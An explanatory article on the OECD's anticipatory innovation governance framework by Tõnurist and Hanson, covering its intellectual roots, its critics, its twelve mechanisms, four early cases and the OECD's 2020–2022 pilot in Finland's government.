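# Anticipatory innovation governance: the OECD concept set out by Tõnurist and Hanson in 2020

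## The 2020 paper and its case against reactive policy making

Anticipatory innovation governance is a government's broad capacity to explore possible futures, experiment and keep learning as part of its wider system of governance. Piret Tõnurist and Angela Hanson set out the concept at length in December 2020 for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation that researches public policy and helps its member countries compare and coordinate it. Both worked at the Observatory of Public Sector Innovation (OPSI), a unit of the OECD's Public Governance Directorate that studies how governments try new ways of working. They argued that governments should prepare for uncertain futures by testing policies and services in the real world as well as by studying scenarios.

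### The paper and its sources

Tõnurist and Hanson set out the framework in *Anticipatory innovation governance* (2020), number 44 in the series OECD Working Papers on Public Governance, dated 24 December 2020. The month before, OPSI had released a short illustrated note of extracts from the paper, the OECD's *Anticipatory Innovation Governance*. The paper is 146 pages long, including 29 pages of bibliography. *Anticipatory Innovation Governance in Finland* (Tõnurist, Hanson and Polchar, 2021) lists Tõnurist as project manager at OPSI and Hanson as policy analyst. Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency, provided seed support and contributed ideas to the paper.

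A working paper does not bind governments. *Foresight and Anticipatory Governance in Practice* (Prítyi, Docherty and Lavery, 2021), a study from the OECD's separate Strategic Foresight Unit, carries a typical disclaimer that the opinions in it do not necessarily reflect the official views of member countries. In the abstract on the OECD website, Tõnurist and Hanson describe an "emerging framework" and leave questions for further research. They built the framework from a literature review, earlier OECD work and discussions with experts from governments and international organisations, but had not yet tried it out.

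Tõnurist and Hanson start from strategic foresight, the structured study of several plausible futures to inform decisions today. Practitioners scan for early signs of change, develop scenarios, and ask what each would mean for policies now in preparation. The Dutch Ministry of Defence used this approach for its vision for 2035, published in 2020. Its planners wrote fictional but plausible scenarios, used these to identify situations in which the armed forces might have to act, and asked what capacities those situations would require. One answer, reported in the OECD's *Anticipatory Innovation Governance Model in Finland*, was the ability to mobilise and scale up quickly and independently.

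OPSI counts a product, service or process as an innovation only if it is new to its context, has been implemented, and changes public value, for better or worse. The first two conditions go back to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who wrote of new combinations put to commercial use. Ministries have no competitors, so the OECD replaced competitive advantage with public value, which is roughly the rights, benefits and principles on which citizens and governments agree. Under this definition, a set of scenarios is not an innovation, however original, because nobody has implemented anything. Unlike traditional foresight, Tõnurist and Hanson's approach calls for governments to act on what they learn about possible futures, and to shape those futures by acting.

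The idea of anticipatory governance predates Tõnurist and Hanson's paper. David Guston, a political scientist at Arizona State University, developed it around nanotechnology at a research centre with funding from the US National Science Foundation. Guston (2014), in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'*, defined it as a broad-based capacity "extended through society" to manage emerging technologies while such management is still possible. It combines foresight, public engagement and what Guston calls integration, in which social scientists work alongside natural scientists and engineers during the research. The OECD also adapted the phrase for a separate technology framework in 2024.

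Leon Fuerth had served as national security adviser to US Vice President Al Gore. In *Foresight and anticipatory governance*, Fuerth (2009) proposed a system with four components: a foresight system, a network that connects foresight to policy, a feedback system that assesses how policies perform, and an open-minded institutional culture.

Tõnurist and Hanson borrowed from both Guston and Fuerth. "Broad-based capacity" is Guston's phrase, and their account of anticipation, with its weak signals and multiple possible outcomes, closely follows Fuerth's definition of foresight. But they place this capacity in the public sector rather than in society at large, and they extend it from technology, Guston's concern, to ageing, climate change and the future of the civil service. Fuerth valued foresight because it lets officials rehearse an action mentally before they test it in reality, where errors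 may be irrevocable. Tõnurist and Hanson want real-world trials to help decide what a policy should be. Fuerth did ask for preset indicators and periodic audits with every policy that goes to the President, but these would measure a policy already chosen.

### From the cost of waiting to the need for experiment

Tõnurist and Hanson describe most policy making as reactive, meaning that officials set priorities from past evidence and respond once a problem is obvious. Their first argument against it, in the OECD's online overview of the paper, is that a government that looks for solutions only after a crisis has struck can face far higher human and financial costs than one that prepared. They cite COVID-19 as a clear demonstration, but they assert the difference without estimating either cost. Governments also pay to prepare for crises that never arrive. Preparation is worthwhile when it costs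 less than the damage it would avert multiplied by the probability of the crisis, but nobody knows that probability under the deep uncertainty that Tõnurist and Hanson assume.

COVID-19 is also an awkward example because at least one government had considered the danger of new pandemics twenty years earlier. Fuerth recalls that Gore spoke to the UN Security Council in January 2000 about a new security agenda that included new pandemic diseases.

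Tõnurist and Hanson are more persuasive on why governments wait. Officials who leave a new technology alone avoid having to justify a risky intervention, and pressure for quick wins draws attention away from slow problems such as demographic change. A crisis can give politicians cover for bold decisions, but a government that waits for one is relying on chance. In the OECD note, they see these tensions in official responses to self-driving cars, cybersecurity and social media platforms, where "wait and see" is good enough until harm occurs.

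Delay does more harm when technology changes quickly. The paper takes the idea of the pacing problem from the legal scholar Gary Marchant: technology changes faster than the rules and institutions meant to govern it. A regulatory problem can change before officials finish the policy cycle meant to solve it. As an example of a better approach, Tõnurist and Hanson cite South Korea's R&D PIE, a model that applies machine learning to research, patent and market data to track changes in technology and find missing links in public research programmes. More than 300 experts took part in its development. Tõnurist and Hanson credit it with better services and more credible policy, but give no measurements. They report only that it was recognised as one of its ministry's best policies, which is weak evidence that it helped regulation keep pace.

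Tõnurist and Hanson argue against relying on better forecasting by quoting Pierre Wack, who had led scenario planning at the oil company Shell. Wack wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985 that forecasts are dangerous because they are often reasonably accurate, yet "sooner or later forecasts will fail when they are needed most", at the major shifts that make whole strategies obsolete. His reasoning was presumably that forecasters extrapolate from the past through models that work only while their designers' assumptions hold. A major shift breaks those assumptions, and by then everyone will have learned to trust the model because of its good record.

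Still, this is a practitioner's judgement, and the note doesn't compare it with a record of actual forecasts. Fuerth gave an example during the financial crisis, which he thought had discredited economics as a form of forecasting. He then applied the same criticism to his own field and asked whether its practitioners could teach governments anything more than to expect surprises.

Acting early has its own difficulty, known as the Collingridge dilemma after David Collingridge, who described it in 1980. While a technology is new, a government can steer it easily but knows too little about its effects to see where it should go, and so risks making misguided or needless rules. Once the effects are plain, people and firms have built the technology into their lives, so steering is slow and expensive, and there may be little left to decide. In a later brief, the OECD (2021) stressed that major changes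 are often easiest and cheapest to shape while they are still emerging, for instance by funding projects to explore how grid-scale electricity storage might work. The 2020 note supports the dilemma with a diagram and a short essay by the critic Evgeny Morozov. Scholars of technology widely invoke the dilemma, but the note contains no estimate of how much early action saves.

The best-supported claim in the argument is that foresight alone seldom changes decisions. Tõnurist and Hanson argue that this is because officials designed the common tools of policy making to react to past events, so these tools have no obvious way to incorporate scenarios. Fuerth saw the result in Washington, where the US National Intelligence Council spent several years on its long-range studies and sometimes drew on hundreds of scholars, yet the studies did not appear to have much effect on the thinking of executive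 branch officials. *Towards anticipatory governance guidelines for public sector organisations* (Tõnurist and Orlik, 2025) reports from OECD research that systematic anticipatory governance is still not widespread and has too little connection with policy development. The OECD calls this failure the "impact gap". Fuerth's account is an insider's impression, and Tõnurist contributed to both the 2020 argument and the 2025 finding. Still, the two accounts agree despite being sixteen years apart and covering different sets of governments.

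Tõnurist and Hanson conclude that governments must learn by experiment, because waiting is harmful, forecasts fail at the wrong moment, early knowledge is poor and scenarios go unread. Policymakers would state which futures they want and which they want to avoid, try a measure in a real setting with some of the people it would affect, and use the results to reconsider both the measure and the goal. Tõnurist and Hanson name twelve mechanisms to make room for this work inside a government.

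The conclusion does not quite follow from the premises. Officials who ignore scenarios because their procedures are backward-looking may also ignore trial results unless those procedures change. Collingridge's dilemma applies to trials too. A trial with a few hundred people shows only how a technology affects a group of that size, while some of the effects that most concern regulators appear only when millions use it. A trial can still provide evidence where there was only opinion, and a chance to stop before much is lost. Trials suit policies whose errors are small and reversible, but Fuerth's preference for mental rehearsal still has force when errors would be irreversible.

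### Nordmann's objection and the replies to it

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, of the Technical University of Darmstadt, had already raised a more fundamental objection to the idea, with Guston's version in mind. Nordmann (2014), in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, accepted that it is always good to be prepared, but doubted that preparation, or the responsible governance of technology, requires even tentative knowledge of the future. Firefighters train for an aeroplane crashing into a nuclear power plant without needing a theory of the future, because such an accident could happen in the world as it is.

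Nordmann argued that people in a world transformed by new technology will have changed along with their tools and will value things differently, so judging their technologies by present standards is a kind of paternalism. Rising sea levels, by contrast, are a trend in the present world, and governments can act on them without imagining the society that might follow the climate crisis. Mind-reading machines depended, when he wrote, on a series of breakthroughs that nobody had made. Anticipating their effects on privacy meant seeking knowledge that is unavailable in principle, above all about how society would develop in the meantime.

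Nordmann thought the attempt could also do harm. Technology assessors who expected the latest science to determine the future energy mix overlooked fracking, an old idea that was already spreading. He also thought that treating the future as an object of design fosters an illusion of control over history, which results somewhat haphazardly from intentions, accidents and politics. He saw this hubris in attempts to solve the Collingridge dilemma by finding the one right moment to intervene.

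Nordmann ended by recommending vigilance, and he named social learning from real-world experiments among the practices consistent with his critique. His argument therefore challenges Tõnurist and Hanson's purpose but not their experimental method. They cite him for their distinction between adaptation, which deals with the unexpected in the world as we know it, and anticipatory innovation, which means "preparing for and shaping the unexpected world", though Nordmann had drawn a similar distinction to show that nobody can coherently anticipate such a world.

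Sergio Urueña, of the University of the Basque Country, answered on behalf of anticipation. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation*, argued that Nordmann had criticised only one way of using the future, and distinguished four:

- Predictivist anticipation treats a picture of the future as a forecast.
- Strategic anticipation fixes a future to reach or avoid and works out the path.
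- Exploratory anticipation opens up several plausible or desirable futures, in order to learn about the choices available now.
- Critical-hermeneutic anticipation examines the visions already in circulation, asking who promotes them and on what assumptions.

Nordmann mainly criticised prediction, which Guston and like-minded scholars had explicitly rejected. He also approved of imagining alternative worlds and of scrutinising the promises made for new technologies. Urueña counts both as anticipation, so he and Nordmann disagree partly over what the word means. But Urueña conceded that strategic anticipation can reproduce the illusion of control. This depends largely on whether participants treat their target as a fixed destination or as an ideal to guide them. Only observing how people run such exercises can show whether they are worthwhile.

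Tõnurist and Hanson quote Guston, who describes anticipation as more about "practicing, rehearsing, or exercising a capacity" than about divining a future. In the OECD note's example, PBL, the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, organises informal dialogues over an extended period. In these, policymakers and other interested parties make their differing ambitions explicit and practise using scenarios, which need not come true for the exercise to be useful.

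The idea of rehearsal is a good answer to the criticism that anticipation tries to predict the future. It is a weaker answer to the criticism that anticipation tries to control the future, because Tõnurist and Hanson also want governments to steer society towards a preferable one. That is strategic anticipation, the kind that Urueña conceded carries this risk. The 2020 note described anticipatory innovation as "more predictive and proactive" than adaptation, but the OECD changed "predictive" to "prospective" in its later report on Finland.

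## What anticipatory innovation governance means and how its mechanisms work

Tõnurist and Hanson built their concept in three layers, which they define in the OECD note:

- Anticipation means creating knowledge about the future in order to act in the present and help bring about the futures "we decide we want".
- Anticipatory innovation means acting on that knowledge by exploring and experimenting with emerging issues or future scenarios.
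- Anticipatory innovation governance is a government's broad capacity to do both and to keep learning from the results.

An energy ministry that studies how home batteries might change the electricity grid is practising anticipation. If it then pays for batteries in one town and learns how households and grid companies respond, it is practising anticipatory innovation. The trial also changes what the ministry is studying, because the town now has batteries. Governance lets the ministry do this repeatedly by providing money, staff, permission and a way to turn results into policy. Tõnurist and Hanson argue that a government's ordinary business will crowd out such work unless it has deliberate and persistent support.

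The concept applies to uncertainty rather than risk. An insurer faces risk when it can use past claims to estimate how many houses will burn down next year. A ministry faces uncertainty when it cannot list all the possible outcomes, let alone estimate their probabilities.

### The experimental loop

In anticipatory innovation, policymakers repeat three steps. They name futures to seek or avoid, experiment with some of the people affected, and then reassess both the policy and the goal.

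The OECD's report on Finland describes traditional policy making as a cycle, often several years long, in which officials research a problem, draft a policy, carry it out and evaluate it at the end. The loop replaces this with continuous evaluation, on the grounds that nobody can know causes and effects in advance and that a policy changes the problem it addresses. These assumptions fit new technologies and social changes better than they fit policy in general. A finance ministry that raises tobacco tax, for example, has decades of evidence about how smokers will respond.

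The same report raises, but does not answer, the question of how a public organisation would work if 20%, 30% or 40% of its current tasks were no longer required. To illustrate with invented figures, a city permit office might handle 1,000 applications a month, of which 200 are simple renewals.

The council and the office's managers first describe a future they want, in which staff spend their time on difficult cases, and one they want to avoid, in which unsafe premises go unnoticed. Then, for six months, permits in one district renew automatically unless the holder reports a change, while a similar district keeps the old procedure for comparison.

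A manager can predict some of the result without a trial. If a renewal takes ten minutes and any other application takes an hour, the office spends about 33 hours a month on renewals and 800 on everything else, so dropping renewals, which are 20% of its tasks, frees only 4% of its time. The office needs a trial to find out whether permit holders report changes honestly, or whether new recruits, who used to learn the job on renewals, now struggle with harder cases.

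At the end, the office might keep a sample of renewals for training and spot checks, which would change the policy. It might also decide that the freed hours would do more good in inspections than in difficult applications, which would change the goal. An ordinary pilot project, by contrast, tests only whether a measure works. The office could then try 30% and 40%, which would mean giving up tasks that need more judgement.

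Officials have less help with this reassessment than with imagining futures. The OECD's *Anticipatory Innovation* (2021), a brief for policymakers, gives 20 examples of tools for detecting, imagining and framing futures and 11 for acting on them, including prototypes, early warning systems and randomised trials. It gives one for measuring impact, "strategic reframing", which means looking for changes in how leaders talk and think about an issue.

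OPSI also gives conflicting advice on measurement. The brief recommends testing results against predefined objectives, possibly with control cases. In the OECD's *Innovation facets part 6*, a blog post about work in progress, OPSI warns that tying anticipatory work to specific indicators can derail it by cutting off radical possibilities. One way to reconcile the two is to decide in advance which harms would stop a trial, but leave open what would count as success. The permit office, for example, would set a limit on unreported safety problems beforehand, but not decide what it hoped to do with the spare hours.

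### How it differs from other kinds of innovation

Governments innovate for other reasons too, and OPSI sorts these into a model with two crossing axes and four "facets", one at each end of each axis. The uncertainty axis runs from improving what already works to exploring what might work. The directionality axis runs from change that leaders direct to change that emerges from below in response to events.

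Enhancement-oriented innovation is at the certain end. For example, officials who use behavioural research to get more people to make a one-time payment are improving a system whose purpose nobody disputes. Mission-oriented innovation is at the directed end, as when a government sets out to cut greenhouse gas emissions dramatically within a decade. Adaptive innovation is at the undirected end, where public bodies respond to a changing environment, for instance by using social media to communicate with citizens. Anticipatory innovation is at the uncertain end. OPSI's example is a government that funds research into how artificial intelligence might affect public services before anyone knows what will be possible or how people will react.

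Strategic foresight supplies ideas for experiments, but it cannot show how people will respond to a decision. It is not one of the facets because scenarios alone do not count as innovation.

Adaptation is harder to separate from anticipation, since both deal with the unexpected. A ministry that opened a social media account once its citizens were already online was adapting. OPSI cites the failure to prepare for how these platforms would affect political information as an example of a lack of anticipation. Governments need both, because some shocks will arrive that nobody explored in advance. When a project finds that a future is already largely locked in, OPSI advises focusing on adapting to it.

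A mission commits a government to a goal and so risks lock-in, where officials keep working from one definition of the problem while the world changes. Governments can use anticipatory innovation to question whether a mission is still relevant, prepare for its side effects and detect problems that may become missions later. Yet OPSI also treats the choice of a preferred future as a sign that a project is turning into mission-oriented work. This is in tension with a loop that begins by naming preferable futures. The two approaches remain distinct only if the people running the loop are willing to give up their preferred future, which is difficult once a minister has announced it.

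### The twelve mechanisms

Tõnurist and Hanson divide the capacity for anticipatory innovation into twelve mechanisms, which they drew from research on organisations, innovation and futures thinking. They use "mechanism" loosely to mean a heuristic or entry point that will look different in every government.

Six of the twelve mechanisms concern agency, which is the ability, motivation and opportunity of public servants and their organisations to anticipate and innovate with the resources they have. The other six concern the authorising environment, which is the system that validates this work and signals that it is in demand, valuable and useful.

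| Mechanism | What it involves | In the permit office (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| **Agency** | | |
| Alternatives exploration and experimentation | Considering options that may conflict with current strategy | Staff test abolishing renewals, although the official plan is to process them faster |
| Data and measurement | Reading and interpreting signals in time | Weekly counts of complaints and unreported changes |
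| Sense-making | Uncovering assumptions and interpreting trends | Staff ask why a renewal ever needed a human check |
| Organisational capacity | Autonomy and resources to explore new ideas | Two officers get time and a small budget for the trial |
| Tools and methods | Ways to create knowledge, think creatively and put ideas into practice | Scenarios, a draft reminder letter, a comparison district |
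| Institutional structures | Institutions that make room for testing | A by-law lets one district depart from the normal procedure |
| **Authorising environment** | | |
| Vested interests and cognitive biases | Dealing with incumbents' interests and with biased thinking about the future | An outsider chairs the review, because managers' budgets depend on case numbers |
| Public interest and participation | Bringing in new perspectives and discussing values | Permit holders and neighbours debate what the checks are for |
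| Networks and partnerships | Working with leading organisations and people who have transformative ideas | The office learns from a city that has already dropped renewals |
| Legitimacy | Creating trust in experiments and in government risk-taking | The council approves the trial publicly and accepts that it may fail |
| Evidence and evaluation | Judging options by their value and counting opportunity costs | The council asks what else the same staff hours could achieve |
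| Learning loops | Feeding results from experiments into policy choices | Results reach the people who write the permit rules before the next revision |

Neither group of mechanisms is enough on its own. If the permit office had trained staff and a good design but no backing from the council, the first accident in an unchecked café could end the trial, and nobody who writes the rules would have agreed to read the results. If the council demanded experiments from an office with no spare staff and no methods, the office would probably produce a strategy document instead. In the OECD's account, agency also depends partly on whether public servants think that they can act and that the methods are useful.

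Anticipatory work most needs authorisation when governments set priorities and allocate money, because it then competes with services people already use. Sceptical colleagues will ask, in OPSI's words, "But what evidence do you have this is going to happen?" OPSI's blog post therefore recommends structural autonomy, political protection and long-term commitment. It also recommends a clear connection to decision makers, because a protected team can easily become irrelevant.

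The two groups overlap more than the table shows. Tõnurist and Hanson place institutional structures under agency, but the OECD's *Anticipatory innovation*, a chapter on the same framework, describes institutions as making up the authorising environment, where they reward some behaviour and punish other behaviour. The list is also not ranked, so a government that can work on only two mechanisms cannot use it to decide which two to choose. The OECD acknowledged that it needed more case research to find out which existing functions, such as budgeting and procurement, help or obstruct anticipatory innovation. After the trial in Finland, the OECD's *Revised model of anticipatory innovation governance* amended the framework to give more attention to motivation, functions and roles.

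### Four early cases

In the 2020 note, Tõnurist and Hanson illustrated the mechanisms with four projects, none of which had begun as a test of their model.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, was setting up a digital regulatory sandbox. In a sandbox, firms test new products under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with relaxed rules. The firm learns whether its product works and what the law requires, and the regulator learns whether the law still makes sense.

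The Swedish innovation agency Vinnova's report on regulatory sandboxes for low-carbon technology, *Förslag till nationell struktur för regulatoriska sandlådor för nettonollteknik* (2025), quotes firms that want to build a test plant without going through the same approval process as full-scale industry. In one suggested trial, a mining company would store carbon dioxide in limestone.

Drawing on OECD guidance, Vinnova recommends identifying the obstacle before setting up a sandbox, because a sandbox is not always the right instrument. A firm may complain about a rule when the problem is unclear guidance, agencies that interpret the rule differently, or a misunderstanding, and relaxing the rule would solve none of these.

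The British regulator's digital sandbox gave firms an online environment for developing and testing early versions of their products. COVID-19 sped up the project because it worsened problems such as fraud and the difficulties of vulnerable customers. Tõnurist and Hanson connect the sandbox to three mechanisms: exploring alternatives, feedback from early users, and partnerships with industry. The sandbox is a weaker example of the loop's second step because a digital test leaves out most of the people a financial product would affect.

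In scenario dialogues at PBL, the Dutch environmental agency, participants state their differing ambitions openly, which illustrates the mechanism for addressing vested interests and cognitive biases. The OECD note credits the agency with overcoming biases in environmental decisions, but doesn't compare the participants' views or decisions before and after the dialogues.

The Our Tomorrows project asked families across Kansas for stories about thriving and surviving. Its organisers collected these with the research tool SenseMaker, then held workshops in which people from different levels of the system looked for patterns. Community Action Labs and small grants paid for local responses, as a portfolio of projects that could each fail safely. Of the four cases, this one gave the public the earliest role, because families described the problem before anyone proposed a solution. But the stories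 were about their lives at the time, so the project is good evidence that officials can gather such signals widely, but weaker evidence on whether a government can explore an unfamiliar future.

Sweden's government created Komet, the Committee for Technological Innovation and Ethics, in 2018. It was separate from the usual departments and had a wide mandate to recommend policy on technologies such as precision medicine and autonomous ships. Its work included learning from other countries. In a survey of regulatory trials, Komet (2019) reported that the German government had written a strategy and a handbook for such trials and set up a network for sharing information.

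Komet finished its work in 2022. One of its last steps was the anthology *Teknikutveckling och förvaltning* (2022), on technology and public administration. In its final report, delivered on 13 December that year, Komet proposed a "collaboration accelerator" for issues that cut across sectors.

Three years later, Sweden was still designing a national structure for low-carbon sandboxes. Vinnova received that assignment in September 2025, with a final report due in May 2026, because an EU regulation obliges member states to set up such sandboxes when eligible firms ask for them. Komet may have prepared the ground, and its influence on other policies could have been greater. Still, its history shows a weakness of temporary committees, which are free to explore but need another body to continue the learning loop once they close.

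### Who chooses the preferred future

The definition of anticipation refers to the futures "we decide we want" without specifying who "we" are. In the loop, policymakers set out the preferred futures, and the people affected join at the second step, as participants in an experiment. The facet model doesn't specify who decides either, since it places anticipatory innovation midway between direction from the top and change from below.

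*The Anticipatory Governance of Sustainable Futures*, Muiderman's 2022 doctoral thesis at Utrecht University, distinguishes four approaches to anticipatory governance that can be used to place the OECD's concept. Muiderman, Gupta and colleagues first set out these approaches in *Four approaches to anticipatory climate governance*, a review of research on how people envision the future.

| Approach | View of the future | What to do now | Aim |
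|---|---|---|---|
| Probable futures | Partly knowable, so experts can assess likelihoods | Plan strategically | Reduce risk |
| Plausible futures | Several are possible and nobody can single out the likeliest | Build society's capacity to prepare | Navigate uncertainty |
| Pluralistic futures | Different groups inhabit and imagine different worlds | Mobilise people to imagine alternatives | Create transformative futures together |
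| Performative futures | Unknowable, so every claim about the future is a political act | Examine whom such claims favour | Expose their effects on present choices |

These are ideal types, and real projects mix them. Muiderman places Fuerth's work under probable futures and Guston's under plausible ones. By the same criteria, the OECD's concept belongs mainly with Guston's work, because Tõnurist and Hanson assume several possible futures and want a lasting capacity to deal with them. They keep Fuerth's focus on the machinery of government. Their discussion of preferred futures and public debate about values comes from the pluralistic approach. The performative approach is the least developed in their framework, although asking whose interests a vision of the future serves would fit under the mechanism for vested interests.

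Mixing approaches can conceal who is in charge. Muiderman studied climate and food planning, mostly in the Global South, and found that most practitioners combined several views of the future, but that the resulting policies were still rather technocratic and geared to prediction. Officials often invited people to imagine futures and then fitted their visions into existing policy frameworks without questioning those frameworks. Part of the evidence comes from *Is anticipatory governance opening up or closing down future possibilities?*, in which Muiderman, Vervoort and colleagues compared climate-focused exercises in West Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia and Central America. Some of the causes Muiderman identified, such as reliance on Western science and funding, may not apply to richer OECD countries, but officials there are surely also tempted to keep only the suggestions that fit an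 existing plan.

The participation mechanism is a partial answer. The OECD wants governments to involve a wider group than the experts and main beneficiaries whom officials usually consult, and expects the group's membership to change as a policy's effects spread. Elections are another route. Before one parliamentary election, Finland's National Foresight Network published scenarios on digitalisation, ageing and the labour market, and the OECD reports that these brought the future into the campaign debate. Voters could at least compare the parties' proposals on these issues.

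The mechanism for vested interests is narrower than it needs to be. It is aimed at incumbents, but a government is also an incumbent, with budgets and past decisions to defend. According to the OECD, the authorising environment limits what officials may explore and what counts as public value, so the people who approve experiments can rule out some futures before the public hears of them.

Neither mechanism includes a rule for settling disagreement. If permit holders in the invented city wanted a person to check every application and the council wanted to save money, the framework's advice would be for them to meet, discuss their values and review the trial results together. The council would still decide. That may be the right outcome in a democracy, but the council's authority comes from its election, and the twelve mechanisms add nothing to that authority or to the permit holders' power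 to object.

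## What happened when Finland tried the model

From October 2020 to mid-2022, the OECD applied the model to Finland's national government. Finland had asked the European Commission for help building anticipation into its ministries' ordinary work, and the EU funded the project. The country already had one of the world's most developed foresight systems, which made it a good test of whether foresight is enough to change policy. Its parliament set up a Committee for the Future in 1993, and the Prime Minister's Office coordinates a Government Report on the Future every four years. Sitra, an innovation fund that reports to parliament, has studied Finland's future for decades.

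### Interviews, workshops and pilots

*Towards an anticipatory innovation governance model in Finland* (Tõnurist, Hanson and Polchar, 2021) assessed the government as a whole. Between October 2020 and February 2021, the OECD team interviewed more than 50 people, including senior officials, policy experts and journalists. The team transcribed the interviews, removed the names and sorted 1,368 observations by theme.

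From February to April 2021, the team presented its findings at ten workshops, most with 7 to 15 participants. Participants rated the main findings anonymously from one to five. The team did not consider these ratings statistically valid and used them to find disagreements worth discussing.

Four pilots followed, from September 2021 to April 2022, each with a task force of Finnish specialists:

- Continuous learning: how adult education could keep up with changes in the skills that employers need.
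- Carbon neutrality: how fiscal policy could take account of uncertainty about the climate transition.
- Child wellbeing: how to plan for children's needs while responsibility for welfare services moved to new counties.
- Politicians and officials: how the two groups could discuss long-term problems together.

The pilots were mostly studies rather than trials. The task forces consulted the people involved, examined foreign examples and drew up proposals. These proposals had not been tried, so they were not yet innovations in OPSI's sense. The fourth pilot came closest to an experiment, because members of parliament, party figures and senior officials took part in facilitated dialogues. The project therefore tested the model much more as a way of analysing a government than as a way of running experiments.

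### An impact gap in a well-prepared government

Most interviewees and workshop participants strongly agreed that Finland had an impact gap. One official described a foresight exercise that senior leaders had attended. The results came back so late that the ministry's strategy process had already moved on, and when it was time to set priorities, people went back to thinking in terms of their own sectors.

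The Prime Minister's Office began work on COVID-19 scenarios in 2020. Once they were ready, it took months to get approval to share them, at first only inside government. The public version appeared in April 2021.

Producers and users of foresight blamed each other. Foresight experts felt ignored, while senior decision makers felt left out and found few surprises in the results. Tõnurist and colleagues reported a preference for highly probable futures that fitted existing plans. They added that the leaders who complained about predictable scenarios tended to be the same ones who hesitated to publish radical ones. Most interviewees knew of no substantive evaluation of foresight work, so neither side had much evidence to settle the argument.

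There was some evidence that officials were missing things. The Prime Minister's Office held 50 dialogues with citizens for the Government Report on the Future and compared the results with its internal scenarios. Many of the citizens' insights had not come up when officials identified the issues.

Across 53 interviews, people mentioned procedural problems, such as the design of the budget and lawmaking, 125 times and individual failings, such as fear of mistakes, 42 times. These counts reflect what people chose to talk about, and officials may find it easier to blame a procedure than themselves or their colleagues. Still, the complaint about budgets was specific. Finland allocates money to organisations, while problems such as climate change cross their boundaries. A ministry that paid for safer housing, for instance, would bear the whole cost even if most of the savings went to the health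 service.

Earlier Finnish governments had promoted experiments, so the idea was familiar, but most experiments still depended on a few enthusiasts. Municipalities needed a special law before they could run a trial of employment services. Reforms also lost momentum at elections, because Finland had no formal procedure for passing lessons from one government to the next.

In the pilots, the OECD found many good practices that officials had carried out once and never followed up. Organisations regularly forecast the skills employers would need, but education planners made limited use of the forecasts. There had been few foresight exercises in child policy, and practitioners had no agreed definition of child wellbeing. The OECD warned of "vision burnout", a risk when governments put their effort into imagining futures and too little into making them happen. It did not measure how common such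 burnout was among Finnish officials.

### The carbon-neutrality pilot

Finland aims to be carbon neutral by 2035, which means emitting no more greenhouse gas than its forests and other sinks absorb. In 2020 the Finnish Climate Change Panel, an independent scientific body, found a gap of about 19 megatonnes between the target and the measures in place. A task force of about a dozen experts and officials met from October 2021 to March 2022. The OECD's *Carbon neutrality and evidence about the future in fiscal and economic policy* sets out what the task force learned. The OECD's summary report on the whole project groups the needs under seven of the twelve mechanisms.

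**Data and measurement.** Finland's climate plans were detailed but did not deal systematically with uncertainty. For example, the panel estimated the carbon sink at 21.4 megatonnes, but there was no agreement on how to count what the forests absorb. If the sink turned out 10% smaller, Finland would have to cut another 2.1 megatonnes of emissions to reach the same balance, and a budget based on a single estimate does not show that possibility. Energy imports were also uncertain. In February 2022, during the pilot, Russia's invasion of Ukraine put Finland's supplies of Russian energy in doubt.

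Officials relied heavily on quantitative models and forecasts. Cost-benefit analysis, a common way to judge public investments, assumes that costs and benefits are fairly predictable and that the structure of the economy stays much the same, but decarbonisation is meant to change that structure. The OECD discussed robust decision making as one alternative. Analysts run a model many times under different assumptions, for instance about energy prices and forest growth, to find the conditions in which a plan misses its goal. They then revise the plan so that it succeeds under more conditions. This helps with known uncertainties, but analysts cannot vary a factor that the model leaves out, so the OECD also recommended qualitative scenarios.

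Staff at the Ministry of Finance mostly had backgrounds in economics and law, and outside experts did most of the climate research. Interviewees feared that modelling knowledge would disappear when the few people who had it changed jobs. A review of the ministry's skills had stalled because the ministry had no clear mandate to work on climate. The UK Treasury, by comparison, had built up a core climate staff of about two dozen.

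**Vested interests and cognitive biases.** The OECD found that fiscal experts had not fully absorbed the limits of their models. Ministries also had interests to protect. Each negotiated separately with the Ministry of Finance, and one stakeholder said the ministries tried to maximise their own share of the money instead of discussing which measures would cut emissions most cheaply.

**Alternatives exploration and experimentation.** A new Finnish coalition negotiates its programme and prepares a budget at about the same time, which leaves few opportunities to consider other options. Many interviewees wanted budget plans covering 10 to 15 years. They found the one-year and four-year cycles too short for a new strategic direction, and 50-year plans too remote to prompt action.

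In a 2021 EU survey, 40% of Finnish respondents thought their government was doing enough about climate change, 34% thought it was doing too little and 25% too much. Finland was the only member state in which "enough" was the most common answer. The OECD took this as a sign that more ambitious measures would be hard to justify to the public, but it did not know whether people were indifferent or satisfied with targets that were already ambitious. If they were satisfied, the problem was disagreement about which future to aim for, which better anticipation would not resolve.

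Officials must defend the cost of a climate measure but seldom have to answer for the consequences of delaying one, so the OECD proposed "accountability for inaction". In Denmark, the responsible minister can lose the post for lack of progress, and Dutch law requires independent reviews every year. In early 2022, researchers told Finland's Climate Policy Roundtable, an advisory body chaired by the prime minister, that current policies would not meet the 2035 target, but such findings were not binding.

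These foreign examples gave Finland ideas, but little evidence of what would work. The OECD acknowledged that it was unclear how much other countries' climate risk analyses influenced their choice of policies. It also knew of no government that had built anticipation into green budgeting, the practice of linking budgets to environmental goals. Finland could have been the first to try, but the pilot ended with options for the government to consider.

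### What the model left out

The OECD concluded that the model worked well as a starting point for diagnosis but gave no clear guidance on what to do about the gaps it revealed. It also reported that all twelve mechanisms were relevant to using knowledge about the future effectively. This is weak support for the list, since its headings are broad enough to cover almost any problem in a large organisation.

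The unranked list of mechanisms also gave no starting point. In the pilots, the OECD found that progress usually began with collective sense-making, in which the people affected by a problem agree on what it is. When important groups missed this stage, misunderstandings spread to the institutions and networks that were supposed to act.

Motivation was also missing. Participants considered all the pilot topics important but did not agree on how urgent they were compared with the rest of the government's agenda. Finnish officials used "oxygen" to mean the time and money a problem receives once leaders consider it urgent. The experts consulted thought the twelve mechanisms were necessary for anticipatory innovation but not enough to get anyone to start. The pilots could not show how to start without enthusiasm, because highly motivated senior officials and experts had helped choose them.

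The model described abilities but did not assign anyone to develop them. Middle managers often had to coordinate work on problems that crossed ministries, as one of their many tasks.

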